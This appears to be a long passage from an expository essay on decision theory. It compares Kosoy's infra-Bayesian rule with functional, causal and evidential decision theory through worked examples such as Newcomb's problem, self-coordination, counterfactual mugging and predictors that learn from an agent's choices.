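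Causal decision theory also needs the agent's probabilities for its own policies and a causal interpretation. The causal interpretation gives a distribution over outcomes for each pair of an actual policy and a policy under consideration. In Newcomb's problem, the actual policy determines what Omega predicts, and the policy under consideration determines what the player takes. A player who thinks she is 30% likely to one-box gives the first box a 30.4% chance of being full whichever policy she considers, so she prefers to take both boxes.

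Evidential decision theory needs the agent's probabilities for its own policies too, because it averages the distributions ν_π into one joint distribution. It also needs a decision tree that shows which choices can follow which, so that the agent can condition on having reached a particular point.

Some problems have no such tree. In one well-known puzzle, an absent-minded driver passes two identical junctions and can't remember at the second whether he has passed the first. To apply evidential decision theory, we would also need a theory of what probability he should assign to being at each junction, but we can apply Kosoy's rule without one.

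| Theory | Form of the belief | What we must add to a functional problem to get it |
|---|---|---|
| Functional | A distribution over outcomes for each policy | Nothing |
| Causal | A distribution over outcomes for each policy, read causally | Probabilities for the agent's own policies, and a causal interpretation |
| Evidential | One joint distribution over outcomes | Probabilities for the agent's own policies, and a decision tree |
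| Disambiguative | One supracontribution over outcomes | Nothing |

### Coordinating with yourself

The theories differ on Kosoy's *self-coordination* problem. Omega flips a fair coin and shows the agent the result. The agent then presses button A, B or C. Button C always pays $3. Buttons A and B pay $4 if Omega predicts that the agent would have pressed the same button had the coin landed the other way, and nothing otherwise. The payoffs are the same as in the stag hunt, but the agent has to coordinate with the version of itself that sees the other result.

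A functional decision theorist always presses A, or always presses B, and gets $4.

A causal or evidential decision theorist's choice depends on what she believes about herself. Once she has seen the coin, pressing A is better than pressing C only if the chance that she would have pressed A if the coin had landed the other way is above three quarters. If she thinks the nine policies are equally likely, that chance is one third, so she presses C. If she then learns that she nearly always presses C, she has even less reason to try A, so an accurate belief about herself can keep her at $3 forever.

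Kosoy's rule also does badly if the agent plays only once. Let the loss be 4 minus the payoff, so that C costs 1, a match costs nothing and a mismatch costs 4. The adversary chooses which policy Omega has predicted:

| Predicted on heads / on tails | Loss counted against "always A" | Loss counted against "always C" |
|---|---|---|
| A / A | 0 | 0 |
| A / B | ½ × 4 = 2 | 0 |
| A / C | ½ × 4 = 2 | ½ × 1 = ½ |
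| C / C | 0 | 1 |
| Worst case | 2 | 1 |

The remaining predictions don't give either policy a higher loss. In the second row, the coin lands heads half the time, and the agent presses A as predicted and gets nothing. The other half, it lands tails, and the agent presses A when the prediction was B, which is a contradiction and so counts as no loss. The total is 2, compared with 1 for always pressing C, so the agent presses C and gives up a dollar.

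A functional decision theorist who is considering always pressing A ignores the prediction "A on heads, B on tails" because it belongs to another policy. Kosoy's agent does not match predictions to policies, so it can rule this one out only by contradicting it, which happens only when the coin lands tails and the agent presses A.

### Three classes of problem

Kosoy uses three definitions to describe when the theories agree. Each applies to a problem stated in the functional form.

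- A problem is *formally causal* if, for any two policies, ν_π and ν_π′ give the same probability to any set of outcomes consistent with both.
- It is *pseudocausal* if two policies have the same distribution whenever every outcome that can happen under one is consistent with the other.
- It is *stable* if there is an optimal policy π\* such that any policy whose possible outcomes are all consistent with π\* is also optimal. "Optimal" here means optimal by functional decision theory.

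| Class | A problem inside it | A problem outside it |
|---|---|---|
| Formally causal | The original Newcomb's problem | Self-coordination |
| Pseudocausal | Self-coordination | Transparent boxes, where Omega leaves the first box empty only if the player would take both on seeing it empty |
| Stable | The same version with transparent boxes | Self-coordination with a coin that never lands tails |

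Newcomb's problem is formally causal because the definition compares policies only on outcomes they share, and no outcome is consistent with both taking one box and taking two. The attendant, who really does respond to the choice, would give the same two distributions.

Self-coordination isn't formally causal. Under "always A", there is a 50% chance that the coin lands heads, the agent presses A and it gets $4. This outcome is also consistent with "A on heads, B on tails", but it is impossible under that policy. The problem is still pseudocausal. Because the coin can land on either side, any two different policies will sometimes act differently, so neither is consistent with everything that can happen under the other.

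In the example with transparent boxes, suppose Omega is perfect and everyone who sees the first box full takes both. A player who would take only the first box on seeing it empty always finds it full, while a player who would take both on seeing it empty never does. Their results differ because of a choice that the first player never faces. The problem is still stable because the worse policy leads to taking both boxes when the first is empty, which the best policy rules out.

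If the coin never lands tails, the agent presses A every time under both "always A" and "A on heads, B on tails", but the first policy pays $4 and the second pays nothing. Apart from the payments, nothing the agent experiences could show it which policy it has.

Every formally causal problem is pseudocausal, and every pseudocausal problem is stable. One sentence in Kosoy's post reverses the second claim, but her definitions and examples make the order clear. *Formalizing Newcombian problems with fuzzy infra-Bayesianism* uses "pseudocausality" for the weaker condition that Kosoy calls stability.

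Kosoy considers pseudocausality a natural requirement. An agent is never absolutely certain which decision problem it is in, so if it observes something it gave zero probability, it should conclude that it is in a different problem.

### When the theories agree

Kosoy's rule always yields the same recommendations as functional decision theory on formally causal problems, even if the agent plays only once. Suppose the agent is evaluating π, and the adversary picks the distribution for another policy, π′. Only outcomes consistent with both policies count. By the definition, ν_π and the distribution for π′ give those outcomes the same probability, so the adversary could have done at least as much damage by picking ν_π. The worst case for each policy is therefore its own distribution, which is the one a functional decision theorist uses.

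Evidential decision theory also gives the same answer as Kosoy's rule on these problems, provided they have a decision tree and the conditional probabilities exist. Causal decision theory does so only if the causal interpretation lets everything depend on the policy under consideration and nothing on the actual policy. A causal decision theorist rejects that interpretation in Newcomb's problem because she thinks Omega's prediction depends on the policy she actually has. The agreement doesn't settle that dispute, but it does show that Kosoy's rule can reach the answer without a causal interpretation or probabilities for the agent's own choices.

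*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* says that its agent takes one box in Newcomb's problem "for the correct reason", unlike an evidential decision theorist. Since both take one box, the problem can't show whether the difference in reasons matters. Self-coordination can show this, but only if the agent plays more than once.

#### Playing again and again

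Suppose the agent plays self-coordination for n rounds and can see the results of earlier rounds. The adversary may choose a new prediction in each round. If the agent always presses A, the adversary can use the prediction "A on heads, B on tails" in m of the rounds. Each time, half the remaining probability goes to a contradiction and stops counting. The surviving probability is therefore (½)^m, and the total loss in the surviving cases is 4m, which gives an expected total loss of

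4m × (½)^m.

This is 2 when m is 1, 2 again when m is 2, and 1.5 when m is 3, after which it keeps falling. The adversary can never get more than 2, however long the game lasts. An agent that always presses C loses 1 in every round:

| Rounds | Worst-case total loss, always A | Worst-case total loss, always C |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 | 3 |
| 100 | 2 | 100 |

From the third round on, the ranking is reversed. Mixing the two doesn't help, because pressing C in just one round raises the worst-case total to 2.5.

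The number of rounds needed for always pressing A to become the better policy depends on how often the agent gets a chance to contradict a false prediction. If the coin lands tails only 1% of the time, the adversary loses only 1% of the remaining probability each time he uses the same trick. He does best by using it about a hundred times, and the agent loses about 146. Always pressing A is then the better policy only if there are at least 147 rounds. If the coin never lands tails, the agent never contradicts the prediction, loses 4 to the trick in every round, and keeps pressing C forever.

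Kosoy's general theorem is that, for any stable problem, her rule and functional decision theory agree beyond some number of rounds. She accepts repetition as a modest requirement, since a learning agent needs some kind of repetition anyway.

She announced her results on a forum without proofs. A companion post to *Formalizing Newcombian problems with fuzzy infra-Bayesianism* proves a closely related theorem. The proof gives later rounds less weight, but the idea is easier to follow if all n rounds count equally. Assume that the loss in each round is between 0 and 1, and let L\* be the lowest expected loss that any policy can achieve in one round. In every round, the agent follows the policy π\* from the definition of stability.

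1. Suppose the adversary picks a distribution under which π\* would lose more than L\*. Some of its probability must then fall on outcomes that contradict π\*. Otherwise, the problem wouldn't be stable.
2. The adversary has only finitely many choices worth considering, so there is a number α below 1 such that at most a fraction α of the probability survives each time he does this. In self-coordination with a fair coin, α is ½.
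3. If he does it in m rounds, the average loss is at most α^m, because no more than that much probability survives. It is also at most L\* + m/n, because only m rounds go badly.
4. When n is large, he can't make both limits much higher than L\*. If m is small compared with n, the bad rounds hardly affect the average, and if m is large, almost no probability survives.

The theorem shows that the best average loss under Kosoy's rule approaches L\* as the agent gives more weight to later rounds. A family of policies that approaches the optimum under her rule also approaches the optimum under functional decision theory. This is slightly weaker than her own claim that the two rules agree exactly after finitely many rounds. The theorem appeared on a forum, not in a refereed paper.

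Kosoy's definition of repetition assumes that the agent sees the whole outcome of each round. She believes the theorem still holds when the agent sees only part of the outcome, but doesn't give an argument.

She also describes a Prisoner's Dilemma in which an agent plays against itself as it would act if a coin had landed the other way. According to Kosoy, a causal decision theorist defects whatever she believes about herself, while the disambiguative rule leads to cooperation if the game repeats often enough. Kosoy says that evidential decision theorists always defect too. That seems too strong, because a player who is sure she would do the same however the coin landed would treat her own cooperation as evidence of her partner's.

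### Can an agent learn such a belief?

An updateless agent's map from policies to histories doesn't fit the usual step-by-step form of a learner's hypotheses, unless the state of the environment includes the agent's policy. *Formalizing Newcombian problems with fuzzy infra-Bayesianism* builds a hypothesis of exactly this kind for any problem with a perfect predictor. Each round of the process goes as follows:

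1. The state contains the policy that Omega has predicted. The hypothesis doesn't give probabilities for this, so it could be any policy.
2. If the agent acts as predicted, the problem determines the chances of each next observation.
3. If the agent does something else, the process stops and no loss counts from then on.
4. At the end of the round, the predicted policy becomes open again.

An agent with low regret under this hypothesis must learn to take one box in repeated Newcomb's problem. In self-coordination, it must learn to press A or B consistently, even if it has always pressed C and never seen a match. The hypothesis guarantees close to $4 a round over a long enough game, so an agent that kept pressing C would have a regret of about $1 a round forever.

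This meets part of Kosoy's original demand, because the form of the belief comes with an account of how a learner would use it. But the result assumes that the agent has such a hypothesis in its class and has low regret. The theorem about repetition concerns an agent that already holds the right hypothesis. It doesn't establish how quickly an agent could find that hypothesis among many others, or whether it could do the calculations in a reasonable time.

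*Formalizing Newcombian problems with fuzzy infra-Bayesianism* describes the rule as an approximation to functional decision theory that a programmer could implement in a learning agent. The rule is optimal or approaches the optimum in every problem the paper covers except one, an unstable version of Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes.

### The rule depends on where we start counting

Adding the same amount to every loss can change what Kosoy's agent does. It doesn't change which option is best under functional, causal or evidential decision theory, because it raises every option's expected loss equally.

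Suppose we measure the loss in self-coordination from $14 instead of $4, which adds 10 to every loss. Always pressing A now has a loss of 10 if Omega predicts A on both sides and ½ × 14 = 7 if Omega predicts "A on heads, B on tails", so its worst case is 10. Always pressing C has a loss of 11, so the agent now presses A even if it plays only once. Adding any constant above 2 reverses the ranking.

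This happens because a contradiction still counts as a loss of zero, so the higher all the other losses are, the more the adversary gives up by choosing a prediction that the agent might contradict.

Kosoy calls this an odd property. She suspects it may be an unavoidable consequence of learning, where it matters that losses have limits, but said she wasn't ready to explain how. The theorem about repetition weakens the objection because it holds whatever constant we add. In a stable problem, the constant affects how many rounds the agent needs but not where it ends up. For a single decision, though, the theorem doesn't help, and the arbitrary choice of constant can determine what the agent does.

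#### An idealised version

We could remove the dependence by adding a larger and larger constant and taking the rule's recommendation in the limit. Kosoy calls the result *idealised disambiguative decision theory*. When the problem comes from a functional problem, the agent considers only the distributions that give its policy no chance of a contradiction, and minimises the worst-case loss among those.

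In self-coordination with a fair coin, the only prediction that completely fits "always A" is A on both sides. Its loss is 0, so the agent presses A without repetition. Kosoy states that in stable problems, every policy optimal by the idealised rule is also optimal by functional decision theory, and that at least one policy is optimal by both. In pseudocausal problems, the two rules permit the same policies.

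The idealised rule therefore looks like an improvement. Kosoy nevertheless thinks that it is incompatible with learning, because its advice can jump when a probability changes very slightly. We can see this by changing the chance that the coin lands tails:

| Chance of tails | Worst-case loss of "always A", original rule | Worst-case loss of "always A", idealised rule |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 0 |
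| 1% | 3.96 | 0 |
| One in a million | 3.999996 | 0 |
| 0 | 4 | 4 |

An agent that has seen a thousand heads in a row can't tell a coin that never lands tails from one that does so once in a million tosses. Under the idealised rule, it should press C with the first coin and A with the second. To follow that rule, it would need to know whether the probability of tails was exactly zero, which it could not learn from any finite amount of experience. Under the original rule, it should make the same choice with both coins in a short game.

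Kosoy gives this as her opinion and hasn't proved that no learning agent could use the idealised rule. But the example suggests a trade-off. The idealised rule doesn't need the original rule's arbitrary constant, but it depends on distinctions that an agent can't learn, whereas the original rule changes smoothly with the probabilities.

### What is the standard?

Kosoy uses functional decision theory as her "gold standard" for the right policy, but she also calls it ill-defined because the problem of logical counterfactuals is unsolved. It's hard to see how agreement with an ill-defined theory could count in favour of another rule.

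She raised this difficulty herself, and proposed to judge theories by whether an agent who follows them would want to commit to a choice in advance. Suppose the player in Newcomb's problem can sign a binding agreement to take one box before Omega makes its prediction. Causal and evidential decision theorists agree that signing would affect the prediction. A causal decision theorist expects to get $990,000 if she signs and $11,000 if she doesn't, because she knows that she would otherwise take both boxes. She would therefore pay up to $979,000 for the chance to sign, while someone who would take one box anyway has no reason to pay anything.

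In Kosoy's formal version, a *precommitment game* is a decision problem with some extra policies that bind the agent at the start. A theory is *precommitment-stable* in the game if at least one of the policies it considers best involves no binding. She gives these results:

| Theory | Where she claims it is precommitment-stable | Where it isn't |
|---|---|---|
| Evidential | Formally causal games | XOR blackmail, where the agent would rather bind itself to refuse |
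| Causal | Games in which nothing but the agent's own later decisions responds directly to the commitment | Newcomb's problem |
| Idealised disambiguative | Pseudocausal games | No example given |

The condition for causal decision theory is her second attempt, because she decided her first was faulty. To compare the theories on the same game, she translates the game's evidential and causal versions into partial beliefs. If a game meets the condition in either of the first two rows, its translation is pseudocausal, and even the original disambiguative rule is precommitment-stable without repetition. So her rule passes this test wherever she can guarantee that an older theory does. She expected a similar result for the original rule in repeated pseudocausal games, but didn't state one. These claims, too, appeared on the forum without proofs.

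The new standard is an improvement because it doesn't require anyone to say what would follow if a mathematical fact were false. It only requires beliefs about the effects of binding oneself, and an agent could learn those by signing some agreements and not others. But it only tests whether a theory is consistent over time, so a theory could pass and still give bad advice. For example, a rule that was indifferent between all policies would pass in every game, since not binding oneself would always be among its best options.

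A causal decision theorist can also accept the result and keep her view. She agrees that she should have signed before the prediction, but sees no reason why an agreement she never made should stop her from taking both boxes now.

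## Whether an agent can learn what depends on situations it never faced

In Newcomb's problem, the player always faces the choice that Omega predicted, but in *counterfactual mugging* she may never face it. Omega, which always predicts correctly, tosses a fair coin. On heads, it asks her for $100. On tails, it gives her $10,000, but only if it predicts that she would have paid on heads.

If the coin lands heads, paying costs the player $100 and gets her nothing, because the prize was only available on tails. Causal and evidential decision theorists therefore both refuse. Before the toss, however, being disposed to pay is worth ½ × $10,000 − ½ × $100 = $4,950 on average, while being disposed to refuse is worth nothing. An updateless agent compares these values and pays.

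Counterfactual mugging is the hardest test so far of Kosoy's demand that agents be able to learn the kind of beliefs a theory assumes. In Newcomb's problem, a player who takes one box and finds $1,000,000 sees both her choice and its result. In counterfactual mugging, she is asked to pay only when no prize is on offer, so she never sees her choice and its result together.

### Making the fact observable

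A value learner would record that paying is worth −$100 and refusing is worth nothing. It would learn to refuse.

In 2019, Kosoy thought that partial hypotheses wouldn't help either. The hypotheses she was using described how an environment responds to what the agent does, so none could express that Omega responds to what the agent would have done if the coin had landed the other way. She added that it was unclear how any agent could learn such a fact from observation.

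Her remedy was *precommitment*. Suppose that before each toss the player can sign a binding agreement to pay if the coin lands heads. Signing is an act she can remember, and whenever she has signed, she gets the prize on tails. Even a value learner can now discover that signing is worthwhile. Its average payoff from signing stays negative only until a toss after signing lands tails, and the chance of ten heads in a row is 1 in 1,024.

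Her records would be the same if Omega checked for a signature and predicted nothing, so what she learns this way isn't quite the original fact.

Demski worried that an agent would make foolish commitments before it knew enough about the world, and suffer for them forever. Suppose an impostor collects $100 from a player when a coin lands heads but never gives her anything when it lands tails. If she commits to paying forever, she loses an average of $50 a round. Kosoy replied that commitments have to expire. If the commitment lasts 100 rounds, the player loses about $5,000 and can then stop.

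Demski agreed that this generally works, except where agents gain by committing before their rivals do. He still hoped for a scheme without an arbitrary time limit. Kosoy thought the agent might be able to choose the limit itself, as long as it was finite. Demski had run into a similar difficulty with logical inductors. If an agent picks its policy after very little thought, it behaves more like one that committed in advance, but it takes longer to perform well. He wanted to judge commitment schemes by whether they helped an agent achieve low regret.

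### Putting the prediction inside the belief

*Belief functions and decision theory*, a 2020 post on infra-Bayesianism, describes how an agent can hold the missing belief without being able to precommit. The construction has three steps:

1. Write down a separate environment for each policy that Omega might have predicted. In counterfactual mugging, there is one where it predicted "pay" and one where it predicted "refuse".
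2. In each environment, send the agent to Nirvana, with infinite reward, if it ever acts against the prediction.
3. Have the agent plan for the worst environment in the set.

The adversary will avoid Nirvana, so it has to choose the environment whose prediction matches the agent's policy. Each environment responds only to what the agent does, but together the environments work like an Omega that predicts the agent's policy.

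The agent also needs a way to update that doesn't make it change its mind when it sees heads. Ordinary updating discards the tails branch, which leaves −$100 for paying and $0 for refusing. The 2020 method keeps a record of what each environment would have been worth in the branches that didn't happen. That is ½ × $10,000 = $5,000 if Omega predicted "pay" and $0 if it predicted "refuse". Heads had a probability of ½, so paying $100 now subtracts $50, which makes paying worth $4,950 and refusing worth $0. The agent therefore pays, as it would have planned to before the toss.

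The theory requires that changes to the agent's policy in the distant future have little effect on what happens now. It allows an Omega that fills a box only if it predicts that the player will take one box for the next 100 rounds, but rules out an Omega that fills the box only if it predicts that she will do so forever. *Belief functions and decision theory* interprets this condition to mean that an agent could work out how its environment responds by making commitments of limited length. The expiring commitments that Kosoy proposed would then be long enough.

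Kosoy's 2025 rule, which counts a contradicted prediction as zero loss, doesn't need infinite rewards. *Formalizing Newcombian problems with fuzzy infra-Bayesianism* applies it to counterfactual mugging. If we define the loss as $10,000 minus the payoff, it is $10,100 for paying on heads, zero for receiving the prize, and $10,000 for getting nothing.

| Omega predicted | Loss counted against paying | Loss counted against refusing |
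|---|---|---|
| She would pay | ½ × $10,100 = $5,050 | $0 |
| She would refuse | ½ × $10,000 = $5,000 | $10,000 |
| Worst case | $5,050 | $10,000 |

If Omega predicted that the agent would refuse but she is someone who pays, heads leads to a contradiction, so only the tails branch counts. The worst case for paying is therefore $5,050, and she pays even if she plays only once. Adding the same amount to every loss raises both worst cases equally here, so it can't reverse the ranking as it could in self-coordination.

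### Has the agent learned anything?

*Belief functions and decision theory* calls its treatment of such problems "cheating, in a sense", because it assumes that the agent already has the right hypothesis. It says the more interesting question is whether an agent with a broad prior could learn the problem by facing it repeatedly. It proves only that if a class of these hypotheses is learnable, then an agent that gives weight to all of them and plans optimally will learn it.

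Experience can still count against the belief about Omega. Suppose a player who always pays meets the impostor. If her belief were true, the chance of a round without a prize would be at most one half. If Omega had predicted that she would pay, she would miss the prize only on heads. If it had predicted that she would refuse, heads would lead to a contradiction, so only tails could happen. Ten rounds in a row without a prize would then have a chance of at most 1 in 1,024, so after seeing them she can reject the belief.

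She also needs to tell her belief apart from rivals. Perhaps Omega doesn't predict anything, and rewards whoever paid the last time it asked. Someone who always pays will see no difference after her first payment. But suppose she decides to pay in odd rounds and refuse in even ones, and keeps to this for 1,000 rounds. On average, each kind of round will include 250 tails:

| | What she does when the coin lands heads | Prizes if Omega predicts her choice | Prizes if Omega goes by her last answer |
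|---|---|---|---|
| Odd rounds | Pays every time | 250 | About 83 |
| Even rounds | Refuses every time | 0 | About 167 |

She can learn which hypothesis is right because the two make very different predictions and the coin randomly picks the rounds in which she has to show what she would do. If she pays in every odd round in which Omega asks, she has good reason to think she would also have paid in the odd rounds in which it didn't ask.

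So Kosoy's 2019 doubt that any agent could learn this from experience seems too pessimistic, at least for an agent that plays many times and records its own policy. But the hypothesis must be in the agent's class from the start. If Omega appears only once, the agent's own dealings with Omega can't support the belief.

The inspection also becomes less useful as heads becomes rarer. Suppose the coin lands heads once in a million tosses. In a single round, the worst-case loss is $9,999.99 for someone who would pay and $10,000 for someone who would refuse, a difference of one cent. If the coin never lands heads, the two losses are equal. Omega would still reward only those who would pay if it asked, but it never asks, so nobody can show that it is wrong.

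### Transparent boxes

The same difficulty arises in some, but not all, versions of Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes. Suppose first that Omega never makes a mistake.

In the *empty-box version*, Omega leaves the first box empty only if it predicts that the player would respond by taking both boxes. A player who would take only the first box if it were empty therefore always finds it full, and gets $1,001,000 by taking both. If Omega misjudged her, she would see that the first box was empty, take only that box and prove Omega wrong.

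In the *full-box version*, Omega fills the first box only if it predicts that the player would take only that box if she saw it full, so her best policy is to take only the full box. But if Omega wrongly predicted that she would take both, she would see an empty box and could never show what she would have done with a full one.

In the empty-box version, the player is willing to give up $1,000 in a bad situation so that it never arises, while in the full-box version she gives up $1,000 in a good situation so that it does. *Belief functions and decision theory* argues that perfect predictors cause trouble only in cases like the full-box version, because a false prediction there keeps the agent from reaching the situation where it could disprove the prediction.

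Under Kosoy's rule, an agent in the full-box version is therefore indifferent between taking one box and taking both when it sees a full box. Its belief guarantees only the $1,000 from taking both boxes when the first is empty. As *Formalizing Newcombian problems with fuzzy infra-Bayesianism* points out, with either policy the agent can have low regret, and it learns to expect an empty box.

A little noise changes this. Suppose Omega fills the first box 1% of the time even for someone who it predicts would take both. A player whom it has misjudged will now sometimes see a full box and contradict the prediction. Let the loss be the shortfall from $1,001,000, and suppose the player takes both boxes whenever the first is empty. Her worst-case average loss per round then depends on what she does when it is full:

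| Rounds | She takes both boxes when the first is full | She takes the first box alone when it is full |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $990,000 | $990,000 |
| 2 | $990,000 | $980,100 |
| 100 | $990,000 | About $366,000 |
| 1,000 | $990,000 | About $37,000 |
| 10,000 | $990,000 | About $4,000 |

The last column approaches $1,000, which is what she gives up by leaving the second box. The policies do equally well in a single round, but from the second round on, taking only the first box is better.

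The less noise there is, the longer this takes. With 1% noise, the worst-case average for taking the first box alone falls to about $500,000 after 69 rounds. If Omega fills the box by mistake only once in a million times, the same drop takes about 700,000 rounds, and without any noise it never happens.

*Belief functions and decision theory* offers two ways to deal with a perfect Omega. The first lets a coin occasionally reverse what the player intends to do, and lets Omega foresee the coin. If Omega predicts that she will intend to take both boxes and foresees that the coin will reverse this, it fills the first box. She sees the full box and intends to take it alone. The coin makes her take both, but her intention has already contradicted the prediction. The second treats the chance of seeing a full box as infinitely small instead of zero, which stops the adversary from ignoring it. This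 recovers the updateless answer, but like the idealised version of Kosoy's rule, it relies on a distinction that an agent can't learn.

### Which problems are fair?

One response is that a good agent doesn't have to solve problems like these. In 2019, Kosoy wasn't convinced that counterfactual mugging was a "fair" problem, meaning one that any sophisticated agent should be able to solve. But she allowed that an agent that suspected it would face such problems might want to build a successor capable of precommitment. Her later rule handles counterfactual mugging, so she no longer needs to exclude it. The rule still fails in the full-box version with a perfect Omega, but she can reply that no real agent is certain that Omega is perfect.

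People who favour one-boxing don't always see a difference between these cases. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz reports that when he taught Newcomb's problem to undergraduates, few of the one-boxers reasoned like evidential decision theorists. Most argued from the value of committing to one box, and after some discussion many agreed that their reasoning also supports one-boxing when both boxes are transparent, a case in which an evidential decision theorist would take both.

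Few academics support theories that agree with the students. *Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* quotes a critic's joke that the academic decision theorists who accept functional decision theory could be counted "on one hand by someone missing four of their fingers". Its author, who claims to be one of those theorists, concedes that the theory may be poorly defined but thinks well-defined variants can do what it was meant to do.

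Demski made a more systematic case for updateless reasoning in 2026. Decision theorists often treat a problem as a single moment, in which someone with certain beliefs asks for advice. Demski prefers to take the position of a designer, who has to explain how an agent with a given way of making decisions could end up in the problem. From this position, the full-box version begins before the player sees the box. It includes Omega working out what she would do with a full box, and her way of making decisions determines the answer.

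He also proposes a test of fairness, which he calls *calibration*. The beliefs a problem assigns to an agent should match what happens when we put that agent in the problem. In the *smoking lesion* problem, for example, smoking is harmless, but smokers get cancer more often because a hidden condition causes both smoking and cancer. A causal decision theorist smokes. But if everyone who follows her theory smokes, with or without the condition, then smoking doesn't predict which of them will get cancer. The statistics she is supposed to believe don't apply to her, so she can't really be in the problem, and Demski thinks we shouldn't hold her choice against her.

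Transparent Newcomb passes this test if we only require an agent to have accurate expectations about what it will observe. We could also require that the agent Omega imagines isn't deceived, so that agent would have to know that the full box it seems to see may be imaginary. Demski leans towards the first requirement because it is more general. If we accept it and judge agents by their average results, updateless agents do best. They pay in counterfactual mugging and take one box in transparent Newcomb.

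Some philosophers think that updateless theories and the older ones answer different questions, one about the best policy and the other about the best act. Demski disagrees because he thinks an agent's decisions should serve a common purpose. A player who refuses to pay on heads saves $100, but being disposed to refuse costs her $10,000 if the coin lands tails. He still allows her to refuse if she only cares about what happens in the real world, because how the coin landed then partly determines her values, and the two branches don't share a purpose.

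Demski acknowledges that updateless reasoning has a drawback. Causal and evidential decision theorists can work from an agent's current beliefs, but an updateless agent also needs a prior from which to judge its policies. It isn't clear what that prior should be for a real agent, or which mathematical truths it should already include. He also describes calibration as a substitute for an account of learning, and thinks we should replace it only with more realistic guarantees about what an agent can learn. So he assumes that updateless agents have accurate beliefs but doesn't explain how they get them, which was Kosoy's original question.

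An agent can learn the relevant belief in repeated counterfactual mugging, so we don't have to choose there between calling the problem unfair and calling Kosoy's demand too strong. In the full-box version with a perfect Omega, the player can't test the belief herself, but she could have good reasons to hold it. She might have read Omega's source code, or watched Omega deal with a thousand other people and seen that the box was full only for those known to take one box. She would have to assume that Omega treats her as it treats them, but if she is right, she can follow the updateless advice and get $1,000,000.

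The player's belief has the same form as the belief in the noisy version, which an agent can learn. The two beliefs differ only in whether one probability is zero or slightly above zero. The full-box version therefore doesn't conflict with Kosoy's requirement that the form of a belief be compatible with learning. It does count against the stronger requirement that an agent be able to test each of its beliefs for itself, because that requirement would rule out advice she could use.

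## Predictors that reason about the agent, and learning without repetition

A player who has Omega's source code can check that Omega is reliable. With enough computing power, she can also run the code and find out what Omega predicted. In *agent simulates predictor*, a problem that Gary Drescher described, this ability costs her almost a million dollars.

Omega is now too weak to simulate the player, so it relies on a general understanding of how she makes decisions and how much she can compute. She is an updateless agent, and she can learn what is in the first box by simulating Omega in full. The contents are then the same whether she supposes that she takes one box or both, so taking both is worth $1,000 more. Omega can work out that she will reason this way without simulating her, so it leaves the first box empty and she gets $1,000.

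In Vladimir Slepnev's formal version, Omega and the player both search for mathematical proofs. Omega has strong axioms but can only look for proofs up to a certain length. The player has weaker axioms but no limit on her search. She can retrace everything Omega did and so prove what is in the box, but she can't prove that Omega's axioms are reliable. If we swap their strengths, she takes one box and gets $1,000,000. She can no longer retrace Omega's search, but she can prove that its prediction will match her choice. A commenter noted that taking both boxes is defensible in the first version, since the player has no proof there that Omega reasons soundly.

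### When the predictor learns from the agent's choices

Demski asked Kosoy what a learning agent would do in a repeated Newcomb's problem where the predictor is much slower than the agent but learns by something like logical induction. He worried that the agent might settle on taking both boxes, or never settle. While the agent takes both boxes, the hypothesis that it controls the prediction implies a higher payoff, but while it takes only one, the hypothesis that it doesn't control the prediction does.

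*Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* gives an example like the first outcome. An agent chooses between a $5 bill and a $10 bill, and gets a much larger reward if the predictor expects it to take the $5. The predictor has the same beliefs as the agent, so it can't foresee when the agent will explore at random. In the rounds when the agent explores, the prediction is the same whichever bill it takes, so the $10 looks better. The agent ends up taking the $10 almost every time and misses the large reward.

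Kosoy answered that it depends on how the predictor works. If it learns from the agent's past choices, the agent will end up taking one box. Unlike a powerful Omega, a weak predictor is simple enough to be one of the agent's hypotheses, so the agent can learn that taking one box for long enough makes the predictor fill that box. If the predictor only analyses the agent's source code and ignores its choices, the agent will end up taking both boxes.

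Demski pointed out that the first answer assumes a patient agent. We can see why in a game with two rounds. One box always holds $5, and the other holds $10 or nothing. In round 1, the predictor knows nothing about the agent and leaves the $10 box empty. In round 2, it expects the agent to repeat its first choice. The agent multiplies its second-round reward by a discount factor δ:

| Plan | Rewards | Value if δ = 0.9 | Value if δ = 0.3 |
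|---|---|---|---|
| One box, then both | $0, then $15 | $13.50 | $4.50 |
| One box twice | $0, then $10 | $9.00 | $3.00 |
| Both boxes twice | $5, then $5 | $9.50 | $6.50 |
| Both boxes, then one | $5, then $0 | $5.00 | $5.00 |

The patient agent starts by taking one box, and the impatient agent starts by taking both. They would switch at a discount factor of 0.5.

Kosoy thought the impatient agent was right, because it prefers to give up future reward for a gain now. She added that the agent would make a binding promise if the predictor could see the promise. By taking both boxes in round 1 and promising to take one in round 2, it would get a value of $5 + 0.3 × $10 = $8.

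Demski thought this suggested a problem. Without the promise, the agent will do something in round 2 that it would have liked to rule out in round 1. He compared it to hyperbolic discounting, in which people prefer a larger, later reward to a smaller, sooner one while both are far off, but switch when the smaller one is close.

Demski then changed the case so that the agent and the predictor both have time to think before round 1, which makes the predictor likely to be right from the start. If it foresees the choices in both rounds, an agent that always takes one box gets $10 twice, worth $13 at a discount factor of 0.3, while an agent that always takes both boxes gets $5 twice, worth $6.50. The impatient agent would have done better by its own valuation as a one-boxer, so Demski didn't believe that it really preferred taking both boxes.

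Kosoy objected that an agent with much more computing power than the predictor can work out the prediction and do the opposite, so it makes little sense to assume that the predictor will get the first round right. She also asked again how the agent would know that the predictor will be right. If the agent has met many such predictors, it will have learned that taking one box makes them fill it, and will take one box.

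Demski accepted that a very impatient agent should take both boxes if the predictor's first guess is fixed, as in the table. He also accepted that learning theory handles a perfect predictor well, however impatient the agent is. The remaining disagreement was about a fallible predictor that can see some of the agent's thinking, when the agent has no experience with that predictor yet.

Demski also worried about an agent that doesn't expect to meet any more predictors. It has nothing to gain later from taking one box now, so it takes both, and even a weak predictor can predict this. If the agent knows which round is the last, it takes both boxes in every earlier round too. The predictor will leave a box empty in the last round whatever happens in the second-to-last, so the agent has no reason to take one box then either, and the same reasoning applies back to the first round. Over ten rounds,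 it would collect $50 instead of the $100 that a predictable one-boxer would get.

Kosoy replied that the agents she finds interesting start out ignorant, and that an agent needs to care about the future to have time to learn. She studies what happens as the discount factor approaches 1, so a last round matters less and less. This is a reasonable way to study learning, but it gives no answer for an agent that meets a predictor only once.

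### Learning from smaller problems

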